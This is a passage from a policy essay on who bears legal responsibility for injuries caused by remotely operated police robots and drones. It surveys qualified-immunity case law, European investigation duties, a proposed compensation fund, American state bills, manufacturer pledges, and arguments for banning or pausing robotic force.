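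Isaacs and colleagues describe the difference between the cases as posture, since the person in the earlier case was lying down and Baxter was sitting with his arms raised. That makes the ruling sound more arbitrary than it was, because the court also relied on the training, the warnings and his flight. Their broader concern is still justified, because defense lawyers in a robot case would have many more such differences to point to, including the delay, the camera, the payload and the software version.

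The court also never decided whether the bite was lawful. Judges may grant immunity solely because the law was unclear, which leaves it just as unclear for the next victim. The Supreme Court declined to hear Baxter's appeal in June 2020 (SCOTUSblog, *Baxter v. Bracey*, 2020). Justice Clarence Thomas disagreed because he thought the immunity doctrine had strayed from the text of Section 1983 (University of Cincinnati, *Recent U.S. Supreme Court Actions*, 2020).

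### When the weapon is new

Tasers have already been through this process. In *Mattos v. Agarano* (2011), the Ninth Circuit considered the cases of two women whom police had shocked. Seattle officers stopped one of them in 2004 for driving 32 miles per hour in a 20 zone. She was seven months pregnant. When she refused to sign the ticket or leave her car, an officer shocked her three times in less than a minute. The other woman was shocked in 2006 while standing between an officer and her husband during a domestic dispute.

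The court held that a jury could find the force excessive in both cases but still gave the officers immunity from the constitutional claims. When the officers used their Tasers, three federal appeals courts had considered such claims and none had ruled against the police. The women therefore lost partly because they were among the first to bring a good case. Their lawsuits still helped later victims, because the judges chose to decide whether the force was excessive before considering immunity.

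The Supreme Court has since made the test look stricter. In *Zorn v. Linton* (2026), a Vermont police sergeant had twisted a seated protester's wrist to make her stand. The majority said that courts generally need to find an earlier case in which an officer in similar circumstances broke the law, and that an officer who read that case beforehand would have known it forbade the "specific conduct". Three justices dissented, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the majority was in effect demanding an identical case. Such a case is unlikely to exist for a shot fired based on a frozen picture.

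However, officers who use new equipment do not always receive immunity. *Arriving at Clearly Established*, a law review article, contrasts *Mattos* with a later Ninth Circuit decision, *Gravelet-Blondin*, which found that a man's right was already clear in 2008 even though the court had not yet decided a Taser case like his. The same court recently refused immunity to an officer who had fired a foam round at a man climbing a fence, reasoning that several cases read together can make the law clear. The officer's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to review that approach in Garcia (2026), *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*. Extreme conduct is also harder to excuse. In a 2012 ruling published by Leagle, a case-law site, another appeals court held that police had no immunity for letting a dog attack a surrendering man for at least five minutes.

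The woman in the hallway could use these decisions to argue that every officer knows not to shock someone who is doing nothing wrong. The operator's lawyers would agree, but answer that this operator thought the target had a knife. Her best reply may be that firing at someone without looking is illegal even without a precedent about robots. She might win with that argument, but she could not count on it after *Zorn*.

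### Supervisors and the city

Under Section 1983, supervisors are liable only for their own conduct, but this supervisor personally approved the shot. The on-scene commander did not approve it, so the woman would have to argue that the commander failed to intervene. In *Baxter*, the Sixth Circuit said such a claim requires that an officer knew or had reason to know about the excessive force and had both "the opportunity and the means" to prevent it. The commander had a radio but only seconds to use it, and may not have known that the operator was about to fire.

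This rule could discourage good design. If five people can see live video and lock the weapon, a victim can argue that all five had the means to prevent the injury. A department worried about lawsuits might give fewer people the video and the lock, which would make a mistaken shot more likely.

Cities cannot claim qualified immunity, but they are not automatically liable for their employees' violations. Since *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a victim has had to show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989) allows a claim over poor training, but only if the city was deliberately indifferent to people's rights. The woman's strongest evidence might be the chief's report about the two earlier freezes, because it would show that the city knew about the fault and still had no rule for dealing with it.

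A victim can lose against both the officer and the city. Carl Bryan fell on his face and broke four front teeth after an officer shot him with a stun gun, and the hospital had to remove the darts with a scalpel, according to Courthouse News. A lower court ruled for the city and its police department. In *Bryan v. MacPherson* (2010), the Ninth Circuit found the officer's use of the stun gun excessive but gave him immunity.

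State law may offer another way to get compensation. In *Mattos*, the pregnant driver could still pursue her assault and battery claims because Washington State's immunity did not cover excessive force during an arrest. Other states protect police differently, so the woman's chances could depend on which state she lived in.

### Suing the companies

Isaacs and colleagues divide injuries by police robots into three kinds. If a robot works properly but police use it for a harmful purpose, they would hold the police liable. If it malfunctions during a suitable task, they would generally presume the manufacturer is at fault. If it completes a suitable task in a harmful and unexpected way, for example by injuring bystanders while catching a robber, they think both may be liable.

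The invented case combines the first and second kinds, because the operator chose to use force and the video malfunctioned. Isaacs and colleagues accept such overlaps. In their view, police might share liability for a malfunction if they had used the robot where a failure was especially dangerous, as with a patrol robot weighing nearly 400 pounds on the crowded platforms of New York's Times Square subway station. A manufacturer might share liability for deliberate misuse if it should have foreseen the misuse and added a lock.

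The woman might not have to find the faulty line of code. Isaacs and colleagues discuss a proposal, first made for self-driving cars, that would let a court infer from the accident and the machine's own data that the machine was defective. The manufacturer could then try to prove otherwise, here by pointing to the update that the contractor had failed to install. The woman could use the same update to show that a safer design was possible.

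The comparison with self-driving cars is limited because a passenger doesn't aim the car at anyone. Isaacs and colleagues also suggest that police should face more liability as their robots become more autonomous, roughly the reverse of the usual approach to cars. Otherwise, a department could reduce its legal risk by leaving more decisions to software.

The contractor could face an ordinary negligence claim for the late update. If it had also supplied the operator, as Campus Guardian Angel supplies pilots, a court would have to decide whether the operator could claim qualified immunity. The Supreme Court denied it to private prison guards in 1997 but granted it to a private lawyer working for a city in 2012.

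Isaacs and colleagues expect police immunity to lead more victims to sue manufacturers, which could make some robots unprofitable. These lawsuits would put much more pressure on the company best able to fix a video feed that freezes than on the people who decided to fire in the hallway of an occupied building.

### Europe's duty to investigate

If the woman had died in a country bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, the state would have to investigate even if her family never sued. The European Court of Human Rights' *Armani Da Silva v. the United Kingdom* (2016) sets out the requirements. Investigators must be independent of the people involved, act promptly and thoroughly, give the family enough access to protect its interests, and allow some public scrutiny. The investigation must be capable of establishing whether the force was justified and of leading to the identification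 and, if appropriate, punishment of those responsible, though it does not have to end in a conviction.

In July 2005, police in London mistook Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian man, for a suicide bomber, and two firearms officers shot him dead on an underground train. No robot was involved, but the commander was in a control room, relying on what others told her. People in the room believed that officers following him had identified him as the suspect, although the officers' log repeatedly called him an "unidentified" man. Two surveillance officers thought he was someone else, but their doubts never reached the commander.

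An independent body took nearly 890 witness statements. Prosecutors found mistakes but charged no individual. They could not disprove that the men who fired honestly believed they were facing a bomber. Under English law, a case against a senior officer required proof of that officer's own gross negligence, so prosecutors could not add together the smaller failings of several people. Instead, they charged the commissioner's office, as the officers' employer, under health and safety law. A jury convicted the office, which had to pay a £175,000 fine and £385,000 in costs. The family later settled its civil claim.

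The judges in Strasbourg found by 13 votes to four that Britain had met its duty to investigate, according to the court's press release, *Armani da Silva v. the UK* (2016). Menezes's relatives did not get the individual prosecutions they wanted, but they did get a criminal conviction of the police force as an organisation and an official account of who knew what. The families of people killed by American police cannot count on such an account.

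European law can also hold a state responsible without blaming the officers who used force. *V v. the Czech Republic* (2023) concerned a psychiatric patient who died after police repeatedly shocked him with a Taser and a nurse gave him tranquillisers. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation mainly because the state lacked proper guidelines and training for such situations, as the Czech Government's *Execution of the judgment of the European Court of Human Rights* (2025) acknowledges. A similar approach would suit the invented case, where the missing rule about old video mattered more than anyone's bad intentions.

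### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for harm caused by machines that learn and then act in ways neither their makers nor their users can predict. Remote operation leaves no such gap in the strict sense, because a person fired the weapon. But responsibility is still hard to assign, because each of the seven people and organisations in the invented case did only part of what led to the injury. Each can truthfully say that the injury would not have happened if somebody else had done their job. People who share a decision may also feel less responsible for it.

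Supporters of police robots reasonably answer that the machine can record the entire chain of events. In an ordinary shooting, investigators may depend on what a frightened officer remembers. After Menezes's death, prosecutors complained of "an almost complete absence of any worthwhile contemporaneous records". Police had not recorded key briefings, and a damaged cable left no footage from the platform. The two officers who fired wrote their statements together the next day, after learning that he was innocent. They described a bulky jacket, but cameras elsewhere in the station had filmed him in a thin denim one.

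Investigators could settle such disputes in minutes with the robot's log. In the invented case, it would show that the supervisor approved the shot while the video was live, that the video then stopped, and that the operator fired six seconds later. Combined with the police radio recording, it would also show whether the commander had time to pass on the warning. The operator may sincerely remember seeing the man with the knife when firing. That would sound like a lie or a terrible mistake without the log, which would lead investigators to start examining the update.

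But good records do not guarantee a good investigation. In June 2021 a Czech police officer knelt on a handcuffed Roma man for more than four minutes, and the man died. PILA's *ECtHR* (2026) reports that the incident was on video, but the European Court of Human Rights found in July 2026 that the authorities had failed to investigate effectively. The court awarded the man's sister €20,000 plus costs, according to *European Court Rules Czech Republic Responsible for Police Murder of Romani Man* (2026) by the ERRC, the Roma rights group that brought the case.

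Records also cannot change the legal standard. A perfect log might show that seven parties each made a modest mistake, none serious enough for a criminal conviction or clear enough to overcome immunity. Remote force can make it easier to establish who did what while leaving nobody legally responsible. This gap in responsibility comes mostly from the law, and lawmakers can close much of it by assigning duties before police use the weapon.

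### Assigning responsibility in advance

The law should require a named person to approve a robot's use of force and should treat that approval as the person's own use of force. The wording of the order also matters. In London, the control room ordered officers to "stop" Menezes, intending an arrest, but the firearms officers apparently understood that they had to stop him from blowing up a train.

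One person, the operator, should be able to refuse to use force. The law should protect the operator from punishment for refusing, and should require refusal if the picture from the robot might be out of date. That requirement is fair only if the system shows how old the picture is. Otherwise, the operator would be responsible for a fault that only the manufacturer and the contractor could fix.

An independent investigator should immediately take custody of radio recordings and written notes, which an outside copy of the robot's log does not protect. On the day Menezes died, an officer collected the surveillance log and then returned it to the surveillance team. Investigators later suspected that somebody had inserted the word "not" into an entry identifying Menezes as the suspect, though experts could not agree on whether anyone had changed it. The operator and the supervisor should give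 their accounts separately. If a department loses its recordings without a good explanation, a court should be able to presume that they would have supported the victim's case.

Independent reviewers need the power to question the manufacturer and the contractor as well as the police, since the most useful facts in the hypothetical case are in the maintenance records. An American grand jury is a poor substitute for a public review, because other departments would not learn from a decision not to charge anyone that they need to install an update.

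The injured person should not have to wait for compensation while the police, manufacturer and contractor dispute who was at fault. The city could pay her first and then recover a share from the companies. It can find out who delayed the update more easily than she can, and having to pay would give it a reason to check for delays before anyone is hurt.

### A fund outside the courts

Isaacs and colleagues go further and propose a compensation fund modelled on the American programme for vaccine injuries. Congress created that programme in the 1980s because vaccines protect many people but occasionally cause serious harm, and lawsuits were a bad way to deal with that harm. A tax on vaccines pays for the programme, and injured people can claim without proving that anyone was at fault.

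For police robots, manufacturers and police departments would pay into the fund, and a special court would decide the claims. Qualified immunity would not apply because the victim would be claiming against the fund, not an officer. Regulators would set the charge for each product based on its features, safety mechanisms and past claims, so a robot whose weapon locked when the video froze could cost less to own. Victims could still sue, but the fund would deduct any money they won from its payment. Isaacs and colleagues suggest government-run insurance as an alternative.

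A fund would help the woman in the hallway a great deal, because she would have to prove only that a police robot had injured her, which nobody disputes. The annual charge for each robot would depend on how many the fund covered. If it paid out $5 million a year, the charge would be $10,000 per robot with 500 armed robots covered, but $100,000 with 50. A new fund would probably need public money at first, and departments might reasonably ask whether a weapon that expensive to insure was worth having.

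The scheme would work less well for suspects, because police sometimes injure people lawfully, whereas vaccines are not supposed to injure anyone. Few lawmakers would vote to compensate a gunman whom a robot had stopped from killing hostages, so for suspects the fund would have to decide whether the force was justified. That would bring back much of the argument the fund was meant to avoid. Lawmakers could start with bystanders, whose claims are the simplest, and require the fund to publish the cause of each injury to prevent a department from paying for the same fault twice without the public knowing.

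## What rules govern armed police robots now?

American lawmakers have passed very little legislation on police robots, and a compensation fund for people injured by them would need a new law. The constitutional limits on force apply whatever weapon police choose. A federal law also restricts dangerous weapons on drones, several states restrict police drones further, and California requires police to get local approval for every robot they own. No state appears to have banned police from arming ground robots, although a ground robot carried the bomb in Dallas.

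Police departments' own rules fill only part of the gap. Guariglia told *Governing* that most American departments have no standards for using drones and robots. New York's police forbid weapons on their robots, but they wrote that rule themselves and could change it.

### How a California law forced the question

California's Assembly Bill 481, which took effect in 2022, requires police to get permission from an elected body, usually a city council, before they buy "military equipment" or keep using what they already have. The council gives permission by adopting a public policy that lists each item and what police may do with it. The law counts remotely piloted ground vehicles and drones as military equipment whether or not they are armed, so it covers a bomb squad's robot.

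Police must also report each year on how they used each type of equipment, any complaints and violations, what it cost and what they want to buy next, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026). They then have 30 days to hold a public meeting. If the council finds that police broke the law's standards, it can refuse to renew its approval or demand changes.

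Assembly Bill 481 does not forbid armed robots, and a council may approve one. But the law required police to state in writing how they intended to use their robots, and in 2022 two departments in the San Francisco Bay Area described uses that alarmed the public.

Oakland was first. Its bomb squad's robots could carry a disrupter, a device that uses a shotgun shell to break open a suspicious package, normally with a jet of water. While officials were negotiating the city's equipment policy that autumn, police asked to keep the option of loading live shotgun rounds for use against a person in an extreme emergency. After journalists reported the discussion in October, the department said it would not pursue armed robots. The police had proposed a new use for a tool they already had, so a rule that applied only to purchases would not have covered it. Popular Science's *New York law would ban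 civilians from weaponizing robots* later described the idea as attaching a shotgun to a robot, which makes it sound like a new weapon.

The San Francisco Police Department bought its robots between 2010 and 2017, but said it first addressed the use of force with them in the 2022 policy. While the city was drafting that policy, Aaron Peskin, a member of its Board of Supervisors, added a sentence forbidding police to use robots as force against any person. The police struck it out and proposed a sentence that allowed them to use robots for deadly force.

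San Francisco's Board of Supervisors approved the policy by 8 votes to 3 on 29 November 2022. Symon (2022) reported in *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approve Police Robots For Deadly Force Situations* that last-minute amendments had tightened it. According to Government Fleet, a trade magazine, the approved wording allowed a robot to kill when the risk of death to the public or officers was imminent and officers could not subdue the threat "after using alternative force options or de-escalation tactics". Only the chief and two senior deputies could authorise it.

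William Scott, the police chief, thanked the city for its "overwhelming support". Symon also reported that, after a week of protests, the supervisors reversed their decision on 6 December, banned the use of robots for deadly force and sent the question back to a committee. Supervisor Dean Preston, who had led the opposition, argued in a press release, *Following Local and International Outcry, San Francisco Reverses Course*, that the city should be reducing the use of force by police, "not giving them new tools to kill people".

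San Francisco's supervisors followed the procedure in Assembly Bill 481 and still approved the use of robots to kill. But the law put the sentence allowing this in a public document before police had used a robot that way, so people could object in time. In Dallas, the public learned of the tactic only after police had used it to kill Micah Johnson.

### San Francisco's rule today

Four years later, the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* still contains the ban, in a single sentence: "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." The ban covers much less than Peskin's sentence would have. The section on robots does not forbid police from fitting a robot with tear gas or a Taser, or from driving it into someone. It allows them to use robots in arrests, critical incidents and searches under a warrant, subject to the department's ordinary rules on force.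 However, the department says it owns no weaponised vehicles of any kind.

The word "deadly" also leaves some doubt about whether the ban covers explosives. In its 2022 statement, the SFPD classed a breaching charge carried by a robot as "intermediate" force, and put it in a higher category only if it seriously injured or killed someone. On that reasoning, police could send a charge into an occupied building and say they had not chosen a deadly option. The current policy also allows explosive breaching tools, including a disrupter attached to a robot, in encounters with barricaded suspects. The supervisors who voted for the ban probably did not mean to permit anything like the Dallas killing.

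The city may end up with a stricter rule for drones. The San Francisco Police Department's *Department General Order 10.12* (2026), a draft published for comment in February, would forbid officers to use a drone "as a force option", deadly or not. If the department adopts that wording, an officer could not spray irritant from a drone but might be able to spray it from a ground robot. The most likely reason for the difference is that the city dealt with drones later and in a separate document.

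The department's report for 2025 gives little sign that the department needs armed robots. Officers used small throwable robots seven times, to find suspects during searches and tactical operations, and nobody was hurt. They used the larger robots only in training. The department flew drones about 1,122 times between January and August, including training flights, and recorded no complaints about them.

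The council needs these reports to decide sensibly whether to withhold its approval, which is its main sanction. In May 2024 Preston accused the department of missing the annual report that the law requires, according to *SF cops haven't disclosed the latest in military gear* (2024), from the local news site 48 Hills. The site's *Cops used robots for search warrants, and now want a robot dog* said that police had delayed a report for months, and that the report revealed plans to buy more military equipment.

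### Drones have more law than ground robots

The main federal limit is section 363 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018, which forbids flying a drone "equipped or armed with a dangerous weapon" unless the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises it. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $25,000. A dangerous weapon is anything used to cause, or readily capable of causing, death or serious injury.

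That definition covers improvised weapons because it depends on what an object can do, not on what its maker intended. It would cover a drone carrying a breaching charge as well as one carrying a pistol. The definition is less clear about less-lethal weapons such as pepper gel or a Taser. The FAA regulates outdoor airspace, so the section may not protect someone who meets a drone in a school corridor or their own hallway. The section also does not apply to machines that stay on the ground.

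State drone laws differ mostly in how they treat less-lethal weapons. North Dakota's 2015 law forbids police to use drones armed with lethal weapons. An earlier draft would have banned all weapons, but lawmakers narrowed it at a police group's request, leaving Tasers and tear gas legal. Minnesota has forbidden police to equip drones with weapons since 2020. Illinois passed a more detailed ban in 2023, covering firearms, lasers, projectiles, chemical irritants and "any other lethal or non-lethal weapon" on police drones.

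Even the Illinois law, which bars police from mounting an irritant spray on a drone, does not stop them from mounting it on a tracked robot and driving it into a building. Lawmakers were responding to public worries about drone surveillance and weapons, and few people then thought about ground robots, which were a specialist tool. EFF argues that an effective policy has to cover both kinds of machine and all bodily harm, including harm from less-lethal weapons and deliberate collisions.

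### The bill California vetoed

In 2024 California nearly passed Assembly Bill 2681, which would have made it illegal to manufacture, modify, sell, transfer or operate a ground robot or drone with a weapon on it (full text in AGORA's *California AB 2681 (Weapons Robotic Devices 2024)*, 2024). The bill counted stun guns, irritants and projectiles as weapons. It would have let police use an armed robot only to dispose of explosives, to train for that work, or to destroy property when somebody faced an imminent, deadly threat.

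The final bill set a weak penalty, a fine of $100 to $2,000, down from $1,000 to $5,000 in an earlier version described in a California State Assembly committee analysis. The maximum fine in the final bill is less than one per cent of what San Francisco paid for its most expensive robot.

Both chambers of California's legislature approved AB 2681 unanimously, according to the law firm Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his *AB 2681 Veto Message* (2024), he supported the bill's aim but objected that it would stop police from using robots "to deploy less-lethal force" against armed, barricaded suspects to drive them into the open or protect officers. Akilah Weber, the bill's author, said she felt "blindsided" by last-minute opposition, according to DroneXL's *California governor vetoes ban on armed police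 drones* (2024).

Newsom understood the bill correctly. It would have outlawed Lubbock's use of a robot to deliver tear gas, and the exception for destroying property would not have exempted it. Anyone who thinks that tactic is safer than sending in officers has a reason to agree with him.

But his objection concerned less-lethal weapons, and the veto also left California without a state ban on robots that carry firearms or bombs. He did not suggest a narrower bill in his veto message, though one could have met his concern by allowing irritants against barricaded suspects and limiting who could approve their use and in what kind of room.

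Weber, by then state senator Weber Pierson, introduced another bill in January 2025, this time without regulating police. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 93* (2025) exempted all federal, state and local government employees acting within the scope of their jobs, and stated that it did not authorise, prohibit or regulate any government's use of robots. Private citizens would have faced the same small fines as under the earlier bill. The bill stalled in committee in May 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB93* (2025), and formally failed in February 2026.

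### Massachusetts

The bill that has progressed furthest is in Massachusetts, where Boston Dynamics has its headquarters. Lawmakers filed the first version in 2023 with support from the ACLU of Massachusetts, and Boston Dynamics told The Robot Report it was proud to have helped develop the bill. Senator Michael Moore announced in *Senate Approves $2.86 Billion to Boost Life Sciences, Climate Tech, A.I* that the state Senate had added a ban on armed robots to a large economic development bill in July 2024. The ban did not become law.

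The state's House of Representatives passed a new version by 155 votes to 1 in May 2026. Athol Daily News' *House approves weaponized drone bill to address real threats* (2026) reported that the chairman of the House's judiciary committee gave two examples of the danger during the debate: a Tennessee man who prepared to attack an energy substation with a drone bomb, and an Arizona teenager who planned to use one on a Pride parade. The threat from civilians seems to have been the easier argument for a ban, but the bill also restricts police.

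*An Act relative to civil rights and technology*, a 2026 bill in the Massachusetts House of Representatives, covers ground robots and drones, and its definition of a weapon includes irritants and projectiles. Anyone who knowingly makes, sells, possesses or operates an armed robot would go to prison for at least 18 months. The bill would also forbid using a robot to physically restrain a person, which would cover a pinning like the one in Lubbock.

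During an imminent threat, the bill allows police to use an armed robot only "for the destruction of property". They could blow open a door to reach a hostage, but could not use the robot's weapon on the hostage-taker. News reports make this exception sound wider. Athol Daily News wrote that police could still use armed robots for "bomb disposal or imminent threats", and Mintz described the exception similarly.

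That line would be hard to enforce in a case like Dallas, where Johnson was behind a wall, because a department could say it was destroying the wall. The bill would partly address this by requiring police to file a public report every three months that gives the target and objective of each use, though police would write the report themselves. Anyone harmed by a violation could also sue.

The bill also has a smaller drafting problem. It lets police test armed robots and train with them for some permitted uses, but its cross-reference leaves out bomb disposal, the main reason police have these machines. That looks like a mistake, and the Senate could fix it in a few words.

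The Senate sent the bill to its Ways and Means Committee on 21 May, and LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) still showed it there at the end of August. The formal session ended on 31 July. Lawmakers can still pass bills in informal sessions until the new legislature meets in January 2027, but any member can block a bill there by objecting, so this one is unlikely to pass this term. If it reached the governor, Newsom's argument would fully apply, because the bill's exception for police is almost the same as the one he rejected.

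### New York

New York has two competing approaches. One, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), known as A399, would ban armed robots and has a matching Senate bill, S3133. The ban would bind everyone "whether or not acting under color of law", a legal phrase that includes police on duty, although Popular Science reported that it would not apply to people working with law enforcement. The only exceptions for officials would be disposing of explosives and destroying property in a deadly emergency. Violators would pay between $25,000 and $100,000, compared with $2,000 in California.

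A399 defines a "robotic device" as a machine that moves on the ground and deals with "uncrewed aircraft" separately. The ban on weapons covers both. But the clause that requires a warrant before police send a machine onto private property mentions only robotic devices, so it would apply to Digidog and not to a drone. This is probably another drafting mistake, since the bill names both machines elsewhere.

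A third bill, S3049, applies only to police. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the executive law* (2025) would stop police agencies from authorising armed robots, any use of a robot that could cause injury, and the use of robots for surveillance. The injury clause makes a list of weapons unnecessary, because a robot that pins someone down or swings its arm at them could cause injury whatever it carries. Such broad wording would also ban many other uses. The bill defines surveillance as any observation of civilians, so police could not send an unarmed camera robot to look for hostages, and it has no exception for emergencies.

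None of the New York bills has left committee. BillTrack50's *NY S03133* (2025) shows that the Senate version of the general ban went back to the Consumer Protection Committee on 7 January 2026. The last recorded action on the other two was on the same day, according to LegiList's *A 399* (2025) and its page for S 3049. Popular Science also described a Montana bill that would forbid anyone, including police, from arming a robot, and a Rhode Island bill that would stop police from acquiring any robot dogs or drones. Neither had passed at the time of its report.

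The table compares what each rule would mean for police. "Improvised use" means using an ordinary robot or tool against a person, as police did in Dallas and Lubbock.

| Rule | Status | Ground robots | Drones | Less-lethal weapons | Improvised use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal section 363 | In force | No | Yes, outdoors | Only if they could readily kill or seriously injure | Dangerous payloads, but probably not collisions |
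| North Dakota | In force | No | Yes | No | Lethal weapons only |
| Minnesota and Illinois | In force | No | Yes | Yes | Added weapons, but probably not collisions |
| California AB 481 | In force | Approval and reports | Approval and reports | No ban | No ban |
| San Francisco policy | In force | Deadly force banned | Draft ban on all force | Allowed on ground robots | Deadly force banned |
| California AB 2681 | Vetoed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Added weapons, except to destroy property |
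| California SB 93 | Failed | Police exempt | Police exempt | Police exempt | Police exempt |
| Massachusetts H.5444 | In Senate committee at last report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Added weapons and restraint, except to destroy property |
| New York A399 and S3133 | In committee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Added weapons and restraint, except to destroy property |
| New York S3049 | In committee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Anything that could injure |

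### Other countries and the autonomous weapons talks

England and Wales regulate the weapon rather than the vehicle that carries it. Under their approval rule for less-lethal weapons, a police force could not mount its Tasers on a drone or a ground robot on its own authority. This avoids the gap in American laws that cover drones but not ground robots. The rule would not clearly cover a bomb improvised in 20 minutes, but the ordinary law on reasonable force and the European Convention on Human Rights would still apply.

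The European Union's drone safety rules exclude police flights, which each country regulates for itself. The EU's AI Act does apply to police. It could affect software that identifies a suspect or marks someone as a threat, but it has little effect on a drone whose operator picks the target and triggers an irritant spray.

In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on farmers marching towards Delhi. Officials in neighbouring Punjab protested that the drones had crossed the state border. That objection would not have applied if the gas had been dropped on farmers in Haryana.

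International talks on autonomous weapons are unlikely to fill these gaps. The talks, held in Geneva, take place under a convention on weapons in armed conflict, which does not govern ordinary policing, and they concern autonomous weapons rather than remotely operated ones. Guariglia opened his November 2026 argument for state bans with these talks, because people fear machines that kill in both settings. But even if the states in Geneva had agreed that month to negotiate a treaty, its rules would probably not have applied to a police officer steering a robot with a joystick.

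A rule for soldiers does not automatically apply to police, and sometimes the police rule is looser. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, forbids tear gas as a method of warfare but permits it for law enforcement.

### What manufacturers have promised

EFF argues that, with so little law in place, whether American police arm their drones depends mainly on the ethics of the companies that sell them. This is partly true, since Axon paused its Taser drone although no legislature had banned it.

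Six robotics companies made the best-known promise in an open letter in October 2022, the month Oakland dropped its shotgun idea. Mintz lists the signatories as Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. They pledged not to put weapons on their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or help others do so. They also promised to review customers' plans where possible and to explore technical features that would make the robots harder to arm. They said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws.

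That last sentence matters for policing because the robots police have used as weapons are mostly older ones. San Francisco's ground robots come from Remotec, QinetiQ, iRobot and ReconRobotics, none of which signed the letter. Remotec also made the robot used in Dallas. The pledge covers agile new machines such as Spot, which police have so far bought mainly to look around.

Boston Dynamics has signed a letter, and it told Popular Science that its terms of sale "prohibit any attempted weaponization of the robot". The contract goes further than the letter because it gives the company some power over a customer who breaks it. The company could refuse repairs, stop software updates, decline to sell the customer another robot or sue. A department that depends on the company for batteries and spare parts would have to take those risks seriously.

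Only the company can use these remedies, and only after the event. A person injured by police with an armed Spot generally could not enforce the department's sales contract with Boston Dynamics. Someone who bought the robot second-hand may never have agreed to the terms. The company may not find out what a department did unless the department publishes it. The threat of a cancelled warranty would also do little to deter a chief who believed that officers were about to die.

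A maker may have little control over how its robots are used once they are widely available. In 2024 Chinese soldiers displayed a rifle-carrying robot dog that observers identified as a Unitree model. Unitree said it did not sell to the military, but the soldiers could have bought the robot through somebody else. Mintz notes that others in the United States have sold robots with flamethrowers and have mounted machine guns on robot dogs.

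A technical lock could be more effective than a contract. For example, a manufacturer might design a robot to block commands from unrecognised attachments. But police can get around such a lock if the weapon has its own trigger and the robot only has to carry it, as in Dallas.

Boston Dynamics also supports legislation, and a representative testified for the Massachusetts bill in July 2025. The company has a commercial interest in such a law, since a video of someone else's armed robot dog makes it harder to sell Spot to a hospital or a building site. Even so, the law would bind competitors that never signed the pledge, and it would give injured people a right to sue, which a sales contract does not give them.

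Ghost Robotics, which makes a similar four-legged robot, sells to the military, and in 2021 it exhibited a robot carrying another company's rifle. Jiren Parikh, then its chief executive, said the company would not dictate to government customers how they used its robots. A police department that wanted an armed robot dog could therefore ask another supplier instead of breaking Boston Dynamics' terms.

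In 2026, Skydio, a major American supplier of police drones, also moved away from restricting how customers use its products. Asked on a podcast about the belief that Skydio would stop the military from arming its drones, chief executive Adam Bry said he had "gotten some things wrong" in this area. He said it was "ultimately misguided" for people in a Silicon Valley office to ban uses that seemed bad to them. EFF concluded that Skydio would not restrict its customers.

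That goes somewhat beyond what Bry said. He was asked about soldiers, and he did not announce that Skydio would help police arm anything. But if a company should not second-guess an army about weapons, as he reasoned, it is not obvious why it should second-guess a sheriff.

San Francisco's police owned ten Skydio drones at the time of their 2025 report and wanted more. If they proposed to arm one, they would need the Board of Supervisors' approval, in a public document, under California's Assembly Bill 481, regardless of Skydio's policy at the time. A sheriff in a state with no drone law could fit the same model with pepper spray without seeking anyone's approval. The sheriff's main legal concern would be whether the FAA considered pepper spray a dangerous weapon.

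## What evidence would justify allowing, pausing or banning these weapons?

No good study shows whether police drones fitted with pepper spray replace gunfire. Lawmakers therefore have to choose among four main positions that rest largely on predictions, many of which researchers could test.

### Ban all robotic force

EFF wants the law to prohibit police drones and ground robots from causing any bodily harm, and wants cities not to buy armed machines at all. The best argument for a ban is that even if police buy an armed robot for a siege that comes once in ten years, officers train with it in the meantime and start to see less extreme incidents as suitable for it. The ACLU said cases like Dallas are far outnumbered by situations in which police might consider a robot but should not use one. It expected the worst overuse to involve less-lethal weapons, because police think less is at stake.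 A total ban is also easy to enforce, because anyone who sees a video of a police drone spraying a person knows that the department broke the rule, without having to judge how dangerous the person was.

A ban could lead to someone's death. If a gunman were shooting hostages behind a steel door, police could not send in a drone to blind him with pepper gel, even if it could reach him. Isaacs and colleagues worry that public anger over such a case could lead lawmakers to scrap the rules in a hurry, leaving things worse than if they had regulated armed robots from the start.

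Supporters of a ban can reply that these cases are rare, while opportunities for misuse would arise every week. Police could also still use unarmed robots for tasks such as carrying in a telephone or pulling a knife away. This is a reasonable judgment, but nobody has the data to confirm it. Supporters should change their minds if departments elsewhere used armed robots for several years and published every use and threat, and independent researchers found that the robots had saved lives without any rise in the total amount of force. People who think that force by machine is an affront to human dignity could still object, because their objection doesn't depend on how often police would misuse the weapons.

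### Pause until there is evidence

The Policing Project proposes a moratorium on police using robots for lethal or less-lethal force. It would bar police from arming a robot for use against a person, using one in a way reasonably likely to kill or injure someone, or physically threatening anyone with one. A separate rule would forbid most deliberate contact without consent, except for search and rescue and for keeping people away from hazards.

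The Policing Project gives two reasons. The first is that American policing has deep structural problems, including weak oversight and legal protection for officers who do wrong, which make robotic force unreasonably risky for now. The second is that researchers need to learn more about how armed robots affect people and their rights. It suggests that the moratorium could last until a task force has studied the issue. The task force might:

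- survey the armed drones and robots on sale or in development, in the United States and abroad
- set criteria for judging them, such as safety, accuracy, transparency and data security
- find out what the public thinks, especially in the communities where police are most likely to use them
- identify the safeguards and rules on force that would have to be in place first
- study the implications for long-term safety and existential risk
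- propose changes to the law, including an end to immunity when reckless or negligent conduct with such a robot injures someone

Its members would include civil society groups and community advocates.

The Policing Project argues that both sides have something to gain from regulation. If a badly planned attempt to arm a robot hurts someone, the public may turn against all police robots, including those used for search and rescue. Very little currently stops police from using armed robots, so opponents also have a reason to support regulation, even though they may fear that any rules will end up permitting them.

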